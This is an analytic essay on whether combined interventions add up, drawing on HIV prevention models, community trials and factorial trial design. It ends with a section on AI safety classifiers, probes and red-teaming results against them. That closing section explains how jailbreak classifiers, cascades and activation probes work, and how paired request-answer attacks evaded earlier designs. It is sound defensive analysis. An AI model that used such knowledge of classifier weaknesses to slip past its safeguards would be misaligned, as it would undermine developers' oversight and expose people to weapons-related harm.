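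Methadone and PrEP are super-additive by about 10%, and methadone and ART are sub-additive by about 6%. The paper calls PrEP with ART "slightly less than additive", although its own figures put the pair slightly above the sum. Either way the difference is under 1%, and the total looks additive only because two larger effects cancel. PrEP and ART reinforce each other among people who inject and overlap among everyone else. At the higher PrEP coverage the two effects are almost exactly equal. (For that pair the paper prints 775 infections averted among people who inject, which must be a misprint, since the total leaves 4,862 for them.)

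Methadone and ART together look better against the independence baseline than against the sum of their separate effects. Calculating that baseline requires the number of infections with no new measures, which an earlier version of the model provides. *Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness of Expanding Harm Reduction and Antiretroviral Therapy* (Alistar, Owens and Brandeau, 2011) projected 33,700 HIV infections over 20 years without new measures. Methadone alone averted 4,700 of these, ART alone 4,080, and the two together 8,300. That is 480 fewer than the sum, but about 90 more than expected if the two acted independently.

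### Why methadone and PrEP reinforce each other

Alistar and colleagues attribute the gain to HIV's two routes of transmission. In their explanation, methadone removes most of the needle sharing, and PrEP then protects people from catching the virus through sex. This explanation resembles the case where measures block alternative routes, but it does not fit the model's own assumptions very well.

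Suppose an uninfected person faces a risk $n$ from needles and a risk $s$ from sex over a short period. Methadone removes $0.85n$, and PrEP removes $0.49n + 0.49s$. A person who takes both keeps 0.15 × 0.51, or about 8%, of the needle risk and 51% of the sexual risk, so the pair removes $0.92n + 0.49s$. This is less than the sum of the separate effects, $1.34n + 0.49s$, because the two measures overlap on the needle route. PrEP protects against sexual transmission equally well with or without methadone, so combining them adds nothing extra there. Over many years this comparison can change, because someone who is exposed often enough will probably catch the virus despite one partial measure, but that can happen even if needles are the only route. If the two programmes recruit independently, only about one uninfected person in 16 receives both.

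A better explanation is how widespread HIV becomes among people who inject drugs. With no new measures, prevalence in this group climbs to about 71% within ten years. One measure alone then often only postpones an infection, as in the earlier calculation with a high reproduction number. If this is the reason, expanding a single measure should also increase its effect more than proportionally. Methadone fits this pattern in the 2011 model, where increasing treatment places eightfold, from 500 to 4,000, raises the infections averted nearly tenfold, from 490 to 4,700. ART mostly prevents infections among people who don't inject, and the number it averts rises roughly in proportion to the number of people who start it.

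The combination also puts more people on PrEP. At 25% coverage, PrEP reaches 13,686 people over the 20 years when used alone and 16,010 when combined with methadone, because methadone keeps more people uninfected and the model sets PrEP coverage as a fixed share of uninfected people. PrEP alone averts about 26 infections per 100 users. At that rate, the extra 2,324 users would account for about 600 of the 855 additional infections averted. This estimate is rough, since some of those users are available for PrEP only because the combination has already prevented infections. But a health service with a fixed supply of pills would probably see a smaller gain than the model predicts.

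### Why methadone and ART overlap

ART goes to a share of infected people, so fewer people receive it when another measure prevents infections. Expanding ART alone brings the number treated to 39,702, and adding methadone lowers that to 36,195. ART then averts fewer infections, but this is hardly a reason to avoid the combination, because many of the people who account for the difference never caught HIV.

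Some of the overlap comes from the model's assumption that, without the ART expansion, 25% of eligible methadone clients receive ART, compared with 2% of other eligible people who inject drugs. The methadone-only run therefore has 13,283 people on ART, against 10,620 with no new measures. Part of methadone's apparent effect is due to ART, and that part disappears once ART is available to 80% of everyone eligible.

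Most of the shortfall is among people who do not inject. Methadone alone averts 1,741 infections in this group, because people who avoid HIV through methadone can't pass it to their sexual partners. ART alone averts 3,179, partly by making infected people who inject much less infectious to their sexual partners. Some of these infections would be averted by either measure alone, so the two together avert 4,492 infections in this group, fewer than the sum of 4,920.

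The result changes again when the outcome is not infections averted but quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which give less weight to years lived in poor health. Methadone and PrEP at 25% coverage are still super-additive, gaining 111,032 QALYs together, compared with 104,752 when their separate gains are added. All three measures together gain 194,720 QALYs, less than the 201,075 from adding their separate gains, even though they avert more infections than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because much of ART's benefit comes from extending the lives of infected people, and people who never catch HIV don't need that benefit.

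The signs of these interactions are more reliable than their sizes. The confidence interval for PrEP's efficacy in the Bangkok trial ran from 10% to 72%. At 10%, giving PrEP to a quarter of uninfected people who inject drugs would avert 509 infections instead of 3,552. *Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness of Oral Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for Injection Drug Users* (Alistar, 2011), an earlier conference version of the PrEP analysis, estimated that all three measures together would avert 10,700 infections, about 1,750 fewer than the published version. That difference is about seven times the 243 extra infections that the three measures avert together, compared with the sum of their separate effects. The overlap between methadone and ART seems more reliable. When the 2011 study varied its inputs at random, the two measures together still averted an average of 570 fewer infections than the sum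 of their separate effects.

### KwaZulu-Natal and the time horizon

Alsallaq and colleagues modelled sexual transmission in KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province where about 23% of adults have HIV. Their package begins with a campaign that tests 90% of adults every four years. People who test positive use condoms more and form fewer new partnerships, for three years on average. Seventy percent of uncircumcised men have the operation within two years, which cuts their risk of catching HIV from a woman by 60% per sex act. Diagnosed people start ART when their CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, falls to 350, and become 92% less infectious.

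The study measures the interaction separately at each time $t$. Let $I_0$ be incidence under existing services, $I_1$ to $I_n$ the incidence with each measure alone, and $I_c$ the incidence with all of them. Alsallaq and colleagues define

$$\text{Synergy}(t) = \frac{I_1(t)}{I_0(t)} \times \frac{I_2(t)}{I_0(t)} \times \dots \times \frac{I_n(t)}{I_0(t)} - \frac{I_c(t)}{I_0(t)}.$$

The product is the independence baseline, so a positive value means the package outperforms that baseline, though it could still fall short of the additive one.

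After four years, ART alone lowers incidence by 33% and the whole package lowers it by 47%, rising to 52% after 15 years. The study plots synergy only as a curve, without giving values. For circumcision and ART without the behaviour change, the curve is positive throughout. With the behaviour change, it is mostly positive and grows in the long run, but dips slightly below zero for short periods before year 20.

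The dips occur because ART and behaviour change act on the same people. Suppose diagnosed people cause half of all new infections. ART for all of them would remove 46 infections in every 100, and a 25% cut in their risky contacts would remove 12.5. If these effects were independent, the two measures together would remove about 53. But once everyone in this group is on ART, they cause 4 of the original 100 infections, and the change in behaviour prevents 1 of those, bringing the total removed to 47. If the undiagnosed half cut their risky contacts instead, the total would be 58.5, the sum of the two separate effects. In the KwaZulu-Natal model, the overlap fades as people return to their old behaviour and as 14.5% of patients a year drop out of ART.

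Other results in the study allow a rough estimate of the sizes. Alsallaq and colleagues also ran the package with ART starting at diagnosis, and repeated both versions with less testing and less circumcision. The table uses these runs to compare earlier ART with three other changes. Its middle columns show incidence as a percentage of its level under existing services. "Neither" means ART starting at a CD4 count of 350, without the other change.

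| Change combined with earlier ART | Year | Neither | Earlier ART only | Other change only | Both | Against additive baseline | Against independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumcision and behaviour change | 4 | 67 | 47 | 53 | 37 | −4 | 0 |
| Circumcising 70% of eligible men instead of 10% | 15 | 60 | 32 | 48 | 24 | −4 | +2 |
| Testing 90% of adults instead of 60% | 15 | 67 | 54 | 48 | 24 | +11 | +15 |

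At 15 years, earlier ART and circumcision together reduce incidence slightly more than they would if their effects were independent, so they would count as synergistic on the study's own measure. They are also sub-additive, meaning that their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Circumcision lowers incidence by 12 percentage points alongside later ART but by only 8 alongside earlier ART, because earlier ART leaves less transmission to prevent.

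Wider testing and earlier ART, by contrast, achieve far more together than separately, because starting ART at diagnosis does little for people who have no diagnosis. This enabling effect is the largest interaction in these figures, but the study's synergy measure cannot detect it because every single-measure run already includes the full testing campaign. Brookmeyer, Boren and colleagues (2013), in *Combination HIV prevention among MSM in South Africa*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of men who have sex with men, where extra testing had a larger effect when PrEP was available.

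The time horizon also determines which parts of the package appear to matter. At four years the result depends heavily on behaviour. The package lowers incidence by 43% if diagnosis leads to no additional behaviour change, and by 53% if the change is about three times as large as under existing services and lasts six years. By year 15 behaviour matters least, and ART and circumcision account for most of the effect. Preventing one infection also prevents the later infections it would have caused, so the full benefit takes 10 to 15 years to appear. Alsallaq and colleagues warn that field trials lasting two or three years could underestimate the benefit.

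### How much the assumptions build in

Models like these usually take each measure's effect on an individual as given and calculate what happens in the population. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* recommends simulation because indirect effects on other people are hard to work out any other way. The approach can reveal interactions that arise from transmission, but not whether two measures help or hinder each other within the same person, because the modellers have already assumed that they don't.

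The models' equations also often push results towards the independence baseline. A typical model multiplies the number of contacts by the infectiousness of one partner and the susceptibility of the other. ART reduces infectiousness and circumcision reduces susceptibility, so the model multiplies the fractions of risk that remain after each measure. The population result departs from independence only if the measures reach the same people more or less often than chance would predict, or if falling prevalence has had time to reduce transmission further.

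In *Potential impact of multiple interventions on HIV incidence in a hyperendemic region*, Blaizot, Maman and colleagues (2016) used survey data to model ART, circumcision and PrEP for women in western Kenya. In the model, ambitious coverage lowered incidence after four years by 46%, 25% and 28% when each measure was used alone, and by 67% when all three were combined. Incidence would have fallen by 7% without them. Allowing for that decline, the combined reduction would be 66% if the measures acted independently and 85% if their separate effects were added together.

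A second model, described in *Combined interventions to reduce HIV incidence in KwaZulu-Natal* (Blaizot, Huerga and colleagues, 2017), gives a similar result for part of the province over a longer period. In the model, ART for everyone with HIV and circumcision aimed at young men together lowered incidence by 57% after ten years, close to the 58% expected if the two measures acted independently. This agreement is weak evidence about how the measures would interact in real life, because the models' structure already makes it likely.

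In one model, two measures together lowered incidence by more than the sum of their separate effects. Khademi, Anand and Potts (2015), in *Measuring the Potential Impact of Combination HIV Prevention in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that universal access to treatment lowered incidence by 43% over 15 years and expanded HIV education lowered it by 8%, but both together lowered it by 74%. The separate reductions add up to 51%, and would combine to 48% if the measures acted independently. The 23-point excess over the sum would make sense if the combination brought transmission close to the epidemic threshold, but the result is so far from those of other models that another model would need to confirm it before anyone planned around it.

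Assumptions about who receives each measure can change the result in either direction. The Ukraine model assumes that everyone who injects has average risk and shares equipment at random. In practice, people who join a methadone programme may also be the most willing to take PrEP. The two measures would then overlap more and probably produce less synergy, since Dodd and colleagues found that synergy tends to be greater when measures overlap less. Offering PrEP mainly to people who don't want methadone could reduce the overlap and increase the synergy.

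The Ukraine model may also miss a benefit of combining PrEP with methadone treatment. In the Bangkok trial, staff watched many participants take their pills, which may have made PrEP more effective. A methadone clinic that sees its clients every day could do the same. But the model assigns PrEP the same 49% efficacy for methadone clients as for everyone else, so its estimate of 855 extra infections averted doesn't include any improvement from supervised doses.

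## Community trials of combined HIV prevention

Between 2012 and 2018, four research teams tested combined HIV prevention on whole communities in eastern and southern Africa. They randomly assigned communities to a package of measures or to a control group, then counted new infections for two to four years. *Population-level viremia predicts HIV incidence at the community level* reports a total of 105 communities and almost 1.5 million people.

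All four packages centred on universal testing and treatment, which means testing nearly every adult and offering ART to everyone with HIV, however healthy. When the trials began, national guidelines mostly reserved ART for people whose CD4 count had fallen to 350. An earlier trial had shown that starting ART immediately cut sexual transmission within couples by 96%, but nobody knew whether health services could find and treat enough people to protect a whole population.

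### The trials and their results

PopART, also called HPTN 071, was the largest of these trials. It divided 21 urban communities in Zambia and South Africa, each with about 50,000 people, into three groups, or arms, of seven (Hayes, Donnell and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of a universal testing and treatment intervention on HIV incidence*). In arms A and B, health workers visited every household once a year. They offered HIV tests, helped people with HIV start ART and stay on it, referred men for circumcision, handed out condoms, and screened for tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections. Clinics in arm A offered ART to everyone with HIV from the start of the trial. Clinics in arm B followed national guidelines, which raised the CD4 threshold for starting ART to 500 in 2014 and removed it in 2016. Arm C, the control group, had ordinary clinic services under the same guidelines.

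The SEARCH trial covered 32 rural communities in Uganda and Kenya. Havlir, Balzer and colleagues (2019) report in *HIV Testing and Treatment with the Use of a Community Health Approach* that the intervention and control groups both began with two-week health fairs offering tests for HIV, diabetes and high blood pressure. About 90% of residents took an HIV test. The intervention group then received annual testing, immediate ART, and access to clinics with flexible hours, short waits and a telephone hotline. The control group received ART under national guidelines.

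The Botswana Combination Prevention Project, or Ya Tsie, compared usual care in 30 communities with a package that combined home and mobile testing, rapid referral to clinics, earlier ART and easier access to circumcision (Makhema, Wirth and colleagues, 2019, *Universal Testing, Expanded Treatment, and Incidence of HIV Infection in Botswana*). Both groups had universal ART from June 2016.

The fourth trial, ANRS 12249 or TasP, took place in 22 communities in KwaZulu-Natal (Iwuji, Orne-Gliemann and colleagues, 2018, *Universal Test and Treat and the HIV epidemic in rural South Africa*). Both groups received offers of home testing every six months. They differed only in the rule for starting ART, which was immediate treatment in one group and national guidelines in the other.

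The table includes viral suppression, the share of people with HIV whose treatment keeps the virus at very low levels in their blood. A ratio below 1 means fewer new infections than in the control group.

| Comparison | HIV testing in the control group | Viral suppression, package and control | Ratio of new infections (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopART, arm A | Usual clinic services | 72%, 60% | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18) |
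| PopART, arm B | Usual clinic services | 68%, 60% | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.88) |
| SEARCH | One community-wide round | 79%, 68% | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) |
| Botswana | Usual clinic services | 88%, 83% | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.90) |
| TasP | Home visits every six months | 46%, 44% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) |

The Botswana result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It is based on 57 infections in the intervention group and 90 in the control group. The planned main analysis, which used a different method, gave a ratio of 0.69 with a P value of 0.09, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

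### PopART's missing effect

Before PopART began, models projected that arm A could have up to 60% fewer infections than the control group, and arm B up to 25% fewer. Arm B did slightly better than projected, with 30% fewer. Arm A had only 7% fewer, although it had the same household visits as arm B and broader eligibility for treatment.

The viral suppression data make the result harder to explain. If infections rise in proportion to the number of people with unsuppressed virus, arm A should have had about 29% fewer infections than the control group, and arm B about 18% fewer.

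Hayes and colleagues considered several explanations. Patients in arm A who started ART earlier than guidelines allowed had to sign a research consent form, which may have put some of them off. But by the end of the trial, 81% of people with HIV in arm A were on ART, against 80% in arm B. People may have taken more sexual risks because treatment was widely available, or health workers may have talked less about other prevention, but participants' reports of their behaviour did not support this. The communities may also have differed in ways that the matching did not account for, such as how often residents had partners elsewhere, though the available data showed no appreciable difference in migration.

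The remaining explanation is chance, which is more plausible with only seven communities in each arm. Judging from the published intervals, arm A had about a third more infections than arm B, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one trial in 50. However, the arms offered much the same services for most of the period in which researchers counted infections, and it is hard to see how earlier treatment could have caused more of them. When Hayes and colleagues combined the two arms after seeing the results, they found 19% fewer infections than in the control group (ratio 0.81, interval 0.66 to 0.99), close to the reduction of about 24% expected from viral suppression. Chance, perhaps together with unmeasured differences between communities, therefore seems the most likely explanation. A joint review of the four trials, *What do the Universal Test and Treat trials tell us*,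 still calls the result unexplained.

A later analysis found a slightly weaker result for arm B. Women made up 71% of the people who enrolled at the start, so *A survey weighted analysis of HPTN 071 (PopART) primary outcome* (Skalland, Tapsoba and colleagues, 2025) reweighted the data to match the age and sex of the communities. The ratio was 0.75 for arm B (interval 0.56 to 1.02) and 1.08 for arm A (0.81 to 1.46). The intervals are wider partly because this analysis used only people who enrolled at the start.

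### What a factorial trial would need

Even a clear success in all four trials would not have shown that the measures were super-additive. A trial that compares a package with usual care estimates the risk with no new measures, $R_0$, and the risk with all of them, $R_{AB}$. Calculating the additive baseline also requires $R_A$ and $R_B$, the risks with each measure alone. Arm B's 30% reduction could come from two groups of measures that would each achieve 15% alone, which would be additive. It could also come from two that would each achieve 5% alone, which would be strongly super-additive, or 25% alone, which would be strongly sub-additive.

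Makhema and colleagues say they could not determine which parts of the Botswana package mattered most. They doubt that circumcision contributed much, because the share of circumcised men in the intervention group rose only from 30% to 40%. The problem extends well beyond these trials. *Investigating combination HIV prevention* draws on a review of 496 publications from high-income countries, which found that synergy within combined programmes was among the least studied subjects.

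Three of the trials come close to separating the effects of testing and treatment. PopART had communities with neither universal testing nor immediate ART, with testing only, and with both. SEARCH and TasP compared testing alone with testing plus immediate ART. No trial began with a group that had immediate ART but no expanded testing. Without that group, researchers can't calculate the interaction between testing and treatment, although the KwaZulu-Natal model suggests that wider testing and earlier ART strongly reinforce each other.

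A factorial trial would fill the gap by assigning communities to measure A, measure B, both or neither. The estimated interaction, $R_A + R_B - R_0 - R_{AB}$, would include random error from all four groups. If the groups are equal in size and equally variable, detecting an interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of one measure in a two-group trial. If the interaction is half as large as that effect, it takes 16 times as many.

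PopART's data allow a rough estimate of how many communities a trial would need to detect an interaction between two HIV prevention measures. The width of its confidence intervals implies that the infection rate measured in one community typically differed by about 20% from the rate expected for its arm. Suppose the rate is 1.5 infections per 100 person-years with neither measure, 1.2 with either one, and 0.75 with both. If the two effects simply added, the rate with both would be 0.9, so the interaction lowers it by a further 0.15, which is substantial. For an 80% chance of detecting this interaction, a trial would need about 80 communities in each of four groups, or 320 in total. A two-group trial of either measure alone would need about 26 in total.

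The factorial trial would be about three times the size of all four real trials combined and 15 times the size of PopART. Its cost would rise roughly in proportion, since household visits, clinics and repeated blood tests account for much of the work. Following more people in each community would reduce the number of communities needed but would also cost money. Each further measure doubles the number of groups, so fully separating the effects of five measures would take 32 groups.

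The group with neither measure would also be hard to maintain. In three of the four trials, control communities moved to universal ART during follow-up because national policy changed. It would have been indefensible to keep them on the older rules once doctors knew that early treatment benefited patients.

Factorial trials are much more practical when the outcome is common and quick to measure. *Opportunities and Challenges in HIV Treatment as Prevention Research* (Tanser, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes one such trial, HITS, which followed from TasP's findings. HITS tests whether small payments and an app designed for men, separately and together, get more men to test for HIV and start care. A single payment of $3 raised men's uptake of testing by more than 50%. A similar design could test many steps in a prevention package, but it would not show whether the package prevented more infections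 than its parts.

### Why the packages fell short of projections

One reason is that care improved in the control groups too. In SEARCH, viral suppression rose from 42% to 68% in the control group and to 79% in the intervention group. Havlir and colleagues think this most likely explains why the two groups had similar numbers of infections. The opening health fairs tested 91% of the control group's residents, so that group had already received a large part of the package. The annual infection rate in the intervention group fell by 32% between the first and third years, but researchers did not measure annual rates in the control group, so the trial can't show that the package caused the fall.

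A model predicted that the infection rate in the third year would have been 0.7% without any SEARCH activities, compared with 0.4% with the full programme, a reduction of 43%. The 43% depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the measured difference between the randomised groups was 5%, and the true difference could be zero.

TasP failed at an earlier step, getting people onto treatment. More than 90% of people with HIV learned that they had it, but by the end only 53% in each group were on ART. Tanser and colleagues report that some people avoided the trial's clinics because their neighbours would guess why they were there. Many felt well, and finding food or earning a living was more pressing. Offering treatment to everyone did not lead more people to take it, so the trial provides little evidence about how well treatment prevents infection.

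Infections from outside a community also limit what a local package can achieve. Suppose 30% of new infections come from partners who live elsewhere, and the package halves transmission among residents. Total infections then fall by 35%, not 50%. The outside infections keep restarting local transmission, so it is harder for combined measures to push the epidemic below the threshold for sustained spread. Misuse that moves to an unprotected AI model similarly limits what a developer's combined safeguards can achieve.

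People moved in and out of the trial communities. About 13% of PopART's study participants left the trial at each of two annual surveys, mostly because they had moved away for good. Valdano and Blower argued in a letter about the Botswana trial, *Universal Testing and Treatment for HIV Infection in Botswana*, that migration could have substantially lowered treatment coverage, so a nationwide programme might prevent many more infections. The trial's investigators agreed that migration mattered. *Metrics of Mobility by Sex are Associated with HIV Incidence* links mobility to HIV risk in the SEARCH communities. But mobility probably can't explain SEARCH's result by itself, since the package also made no significant difference among residents who stayed put, though some of them may have had partners who travelled.

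Testing and treatment also failed to reach many of the people who contributed most to transmission. At the end of PopART, about 84% of women with HIV in arms A and B were on ART, compared with 73% of men. In SEARCH's intervention group, only 55% of people aged 15 to 24 with HIV had suppressed virus, compared with 79% of everyone with HIV. Young people in PopART also seemed to benefit less. In arm B, the ratio of new infections was 0.58 for people aged 25 and over but 0.92 for those aged 18 to 24. This is consistent with young people tending to have partners of similar age, who were less likely to be on treatment.

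Projections for other places have also been more optimistic than measurements. Kremer, Kamali and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling the impact of combining HIV prevention interventions on HIV dynamics*, simulated condoms, circumcision, testing, ART and PrEP in Ugandan fishing communities. Their best scenario lowered the infection rate by 87% after 15 years. An earlier study that followed residents of such communities from 2011 to 2017 measured a 48% fall as services expanded. The comparison is loose because the modelled reductions ranged from 31% to 87% and the periods differ. Longer programmes should prevent more infections, as Alsallaq and colleagues warned when they questioned trials lasting two or three years.

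### Do protected people take more risks?

A safeguard can lose some of its value if people respond to it by taking more risks, a reaction called behavioural compensation. Partial safeguards are much more vulnerable to this than nearly complete ones. If a measure blocks a share $e$ of transmission, risky contacts must rise to $1/(1-e)$ times their old level to cancel its benefit. That is 2.5 times for circumcision, which lowers a man's risk by 60%, and 25 times for ART, which blocks 96% of transmission.

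Some evidence suggests that people compensate for PrEP by using condoms less. In yearly surveys of gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney, the share who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46% to 31% between 2013 and 2017, while PrEP use spread quickly. Yet new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by about a quarter in New South Wales, which includes Sydney, in the year after a rapid PrEP roll-out. PrEP therefore more than made up for the decline in condom use as far as HIV was concerned, but it does not prevent the other infections that condoms do.

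Kremer and colleagues also mention, as a possible sign of risk compensation, that uninfected people who repeatedly accept testing and counselling may be more likely to take sexual risks. This is weak evidence, since people who already take risks have more reason to keep getting tested.

The African trials provide little support for a large effect of risk compensation. It could explain the result in PopART's arm A only if risky contacts were about a third more frequent there than in the control group, and participants' answers gave no sign of this. People do underreport sexual behaviour, but this could hide the difference only if they underreported more in arm A than elsewhere. General compensation also fits poorly with arm B, which had the same household visits as arm A and similar ART coverage, but fewer infections than its level of viral suppression would predict.

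### A stronger drug and missing services

PrEP has become a much stronger part of combined prevention since these trials ended. Lenacapavir, injected every six months, replaces the daily pill. In PURPOSE 1, a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 women who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received standard daily pills. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the World Health Organization recommended it the following month. Zambia, one of the two countries in the PopART trial, received its first supplies that November.

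The injection could help the people whom universal testing and treatment protected least. Women accounted for 63% of the 704 new infections in SEARCH, according to *Characteristics of HIV seroconverters in the setting of universal test and treat*, and a woman can use PrEP whether or not her partner has ever been tested. But because the injection gives near-complete protection, other measures can add little for the same person. It is most likely to produce super-additivity across the population, if it reaches people outside the treatment programme and helps bring transmission below the threshold. No community trial has yet measured that effect.

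Meanwhile, health services lost other components. In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, including money from PEPFAR, its global HIV programme, which had helped fund the SEARCH and Botswana trials. A waiver in February let treatment and testing resume but restricted PrEP to pregnant and breastfeeding women. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, projected that a permanent end to PEPFAR's support would cause about six million additional infections by 2029. The estimate comes from modelling the loss of many services at once, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

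The effect of withdrawing a measure depends on what remains. If A and B are both in use, removing A raises the risk by

$$R_B - R_{AB} = (R_0 - R_A) + (R_A + R_B - R_0 - R_{AB}),$$

which is A's effect alone plus the interaction. Cutting one part of a super-additive package therefore does more damage than that part's separate effect would suggest. In the KwaZulu-Natal model, wider testing lowered incidence by 19 percentage points after 15 years when ART started late. With early ART in place, doing without the wider testing raised incidence by 30 points. For circumcision the pattern was reversed, so doing without it cost less alongside early ART than alongside late ART.

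These figures compare programmes that always had a component with programmes that never did, and suddenly cutting a component can have a different effect. Men who have been circumcised stay protected for life even if the service closes. A person who stops ART can become infectious again within weeks, and lenacapavir wears off in the months after the last injection.

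## Classifiers and internal probes around one model

A factorial trial of two HIV measures would need hundreds of communities. Two filters on an AI model are much easier to test, because a developer can send the same few thousand attacks through each filter alone and through both together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published part of such a test for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

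### Separate classifiers for request and answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) add two classifiers to a model. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads only the answer and updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Both are language models fine-tuned on examples that another model writes from a "constitution". This is a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. To cover a new threat, developers change the list and generate new examples.

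Sharma and colleagues did not expect either classifier to be robust alone. They trained the input classifier partly to protect the output classifier, by blocking requests designed to keep it from detecting harmful outputs.

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested a prototype. The 405 people invited were offered up to $15,000 to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many harmless requests. A more practical version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws,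 found one universal jailbreak.

The drop in successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% reflects two measures, the classifiers and the model's own refusal training, which already stopped 14% of the attacks without them. The classifiers' miss rate around a model without that training is unknown. It must lie between 4.4%, if they would also catch everything the training catches, and 18.4%, if they would catch none of it. The combination is additive only if the rate is 18.4%, and sub-additive if it is any lower.

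### Judging the answer in the light of the request

Some requests and answers look harmless separately but are recognisably harmful when read together. Further testing showed that the 2025 design was weak against attacks that use such pairs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then monitors the answer in the context of the request.

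Red-teamers now had eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got more than five of them answered in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old design got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

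The single exchange classifier did better than the two older classifiers. The additive baseline is an upper limit for two filters only if each decides separately. An exchange classifier combines the information before deciding, so it can block a conversation that neither older classifier would have stopped. Part of the improvement may simply come from using a larger model to check answers than the old design did, which made the exchange classifier 50% more expensive to run.

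### What a cascade saves

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. Because the first stage escalates conversations instead of refusing them, it can flag about 10% of traffic without disrupting 10% of users. Hepatitis C testing works similarly. Everyone gets a cheap antibody test, and only those who test positive are tested for the virus itself.

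If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Here the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, so the cascade should use 0.33 + 0.10 = 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The measured reduction from the earlier exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, but an updated second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have reduced compute by a factor of 3 without the cascade.

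A plain cascade blocks an attack only if both stages flag it, so it can never catch more attacks than the second stage would catch alone. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second flags 98% of those, the cascade blocks about 97%. A cascade can still improve accuracy because the first stage saves compute, which the developer can use to run a larger second stage. If the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the second stage can use about 18 times as much compute per input as a classifier that reads everything, for the same total compute. A much larger classifier will usually catch enough additional attacks to more than make up for the few that the first stage misses.

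### A probe on the model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues then looked for a cheaper first stage and found one in computations that the protected model performs anyway. At each token $t$, their probe takes the activations $a_t$ from every layer of the model and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b).$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the resulting score into a number between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

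The training labels apply to complete exchanges, but the probe must score an answer while the model is still producing it. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single high-scoring token doesn't get a harmless answer flagged. Both changes lowered the miss rate.

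They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

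### Which baseline the pair beats

The probe and classifier together stop more attacks than the better of the two alone, while refusing harmless requests at the same rate. This is an easier standard to meet than either the additive or the independence baseline. The pair can't meet the additive baseline, because each filter alone already averts nearly all the harm. The independence baseline depends on how many of the attacks would succeed against an unguarded model. If half would, two independent filters that each miss about 1.4% of all attacks would together let through about 3 of the 7,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, which suggests that the pair is closer to independence but doesn't show that it is fully independent.

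Averaging scores can also block a conversation that both filters score as only moderately suspicious, which separate vetoes would let through. A simplified model shows how much this benefit depends on the correlation between the filters' scores. Suppose each filter's scores follow a bell curve, with attacks scoring higher on average than harmless conversations. Averaging two scores cancels some of the random variation, so the developer can lower the threshold for blocking and still refuse only 0.1% of harmless traffic. The table compares a pair of strong filters, each missing 1.4% of attacks alone, with a pair of weak ones, each blocking 14% of attacks alone. The correlation is between the two filters' scores within each kind of conversation, attack or harmless.

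| Correlation | Attacks missed by the strong pair | Attacks blocked by the weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.65% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 14% |

With uncorrelated scores, the weak pair blocks 40% of attacks, well above the 28% sum of their separate effects. Filters on a single path can therefore be super-additive if they pool their scores, and weak filters have the most room to exceed the sum. But a correlation of 0.5 is enough to bring the weak pair below 28%. For the strong pair, the same correlation raises the miss rate about 200-fold, from far below the independence baseline of 0.02% to well above it.

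A probe and an external classifier are likely to make different mistakes. To give a useful answer, the protected model has to infer what the user wants, and some trace of that should appear in its activations. A smaller external classifier may fail to interpret the same text correctly, but it can evaluate the whole exchange in ways that a simple probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can't. Anthropic adds that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output.

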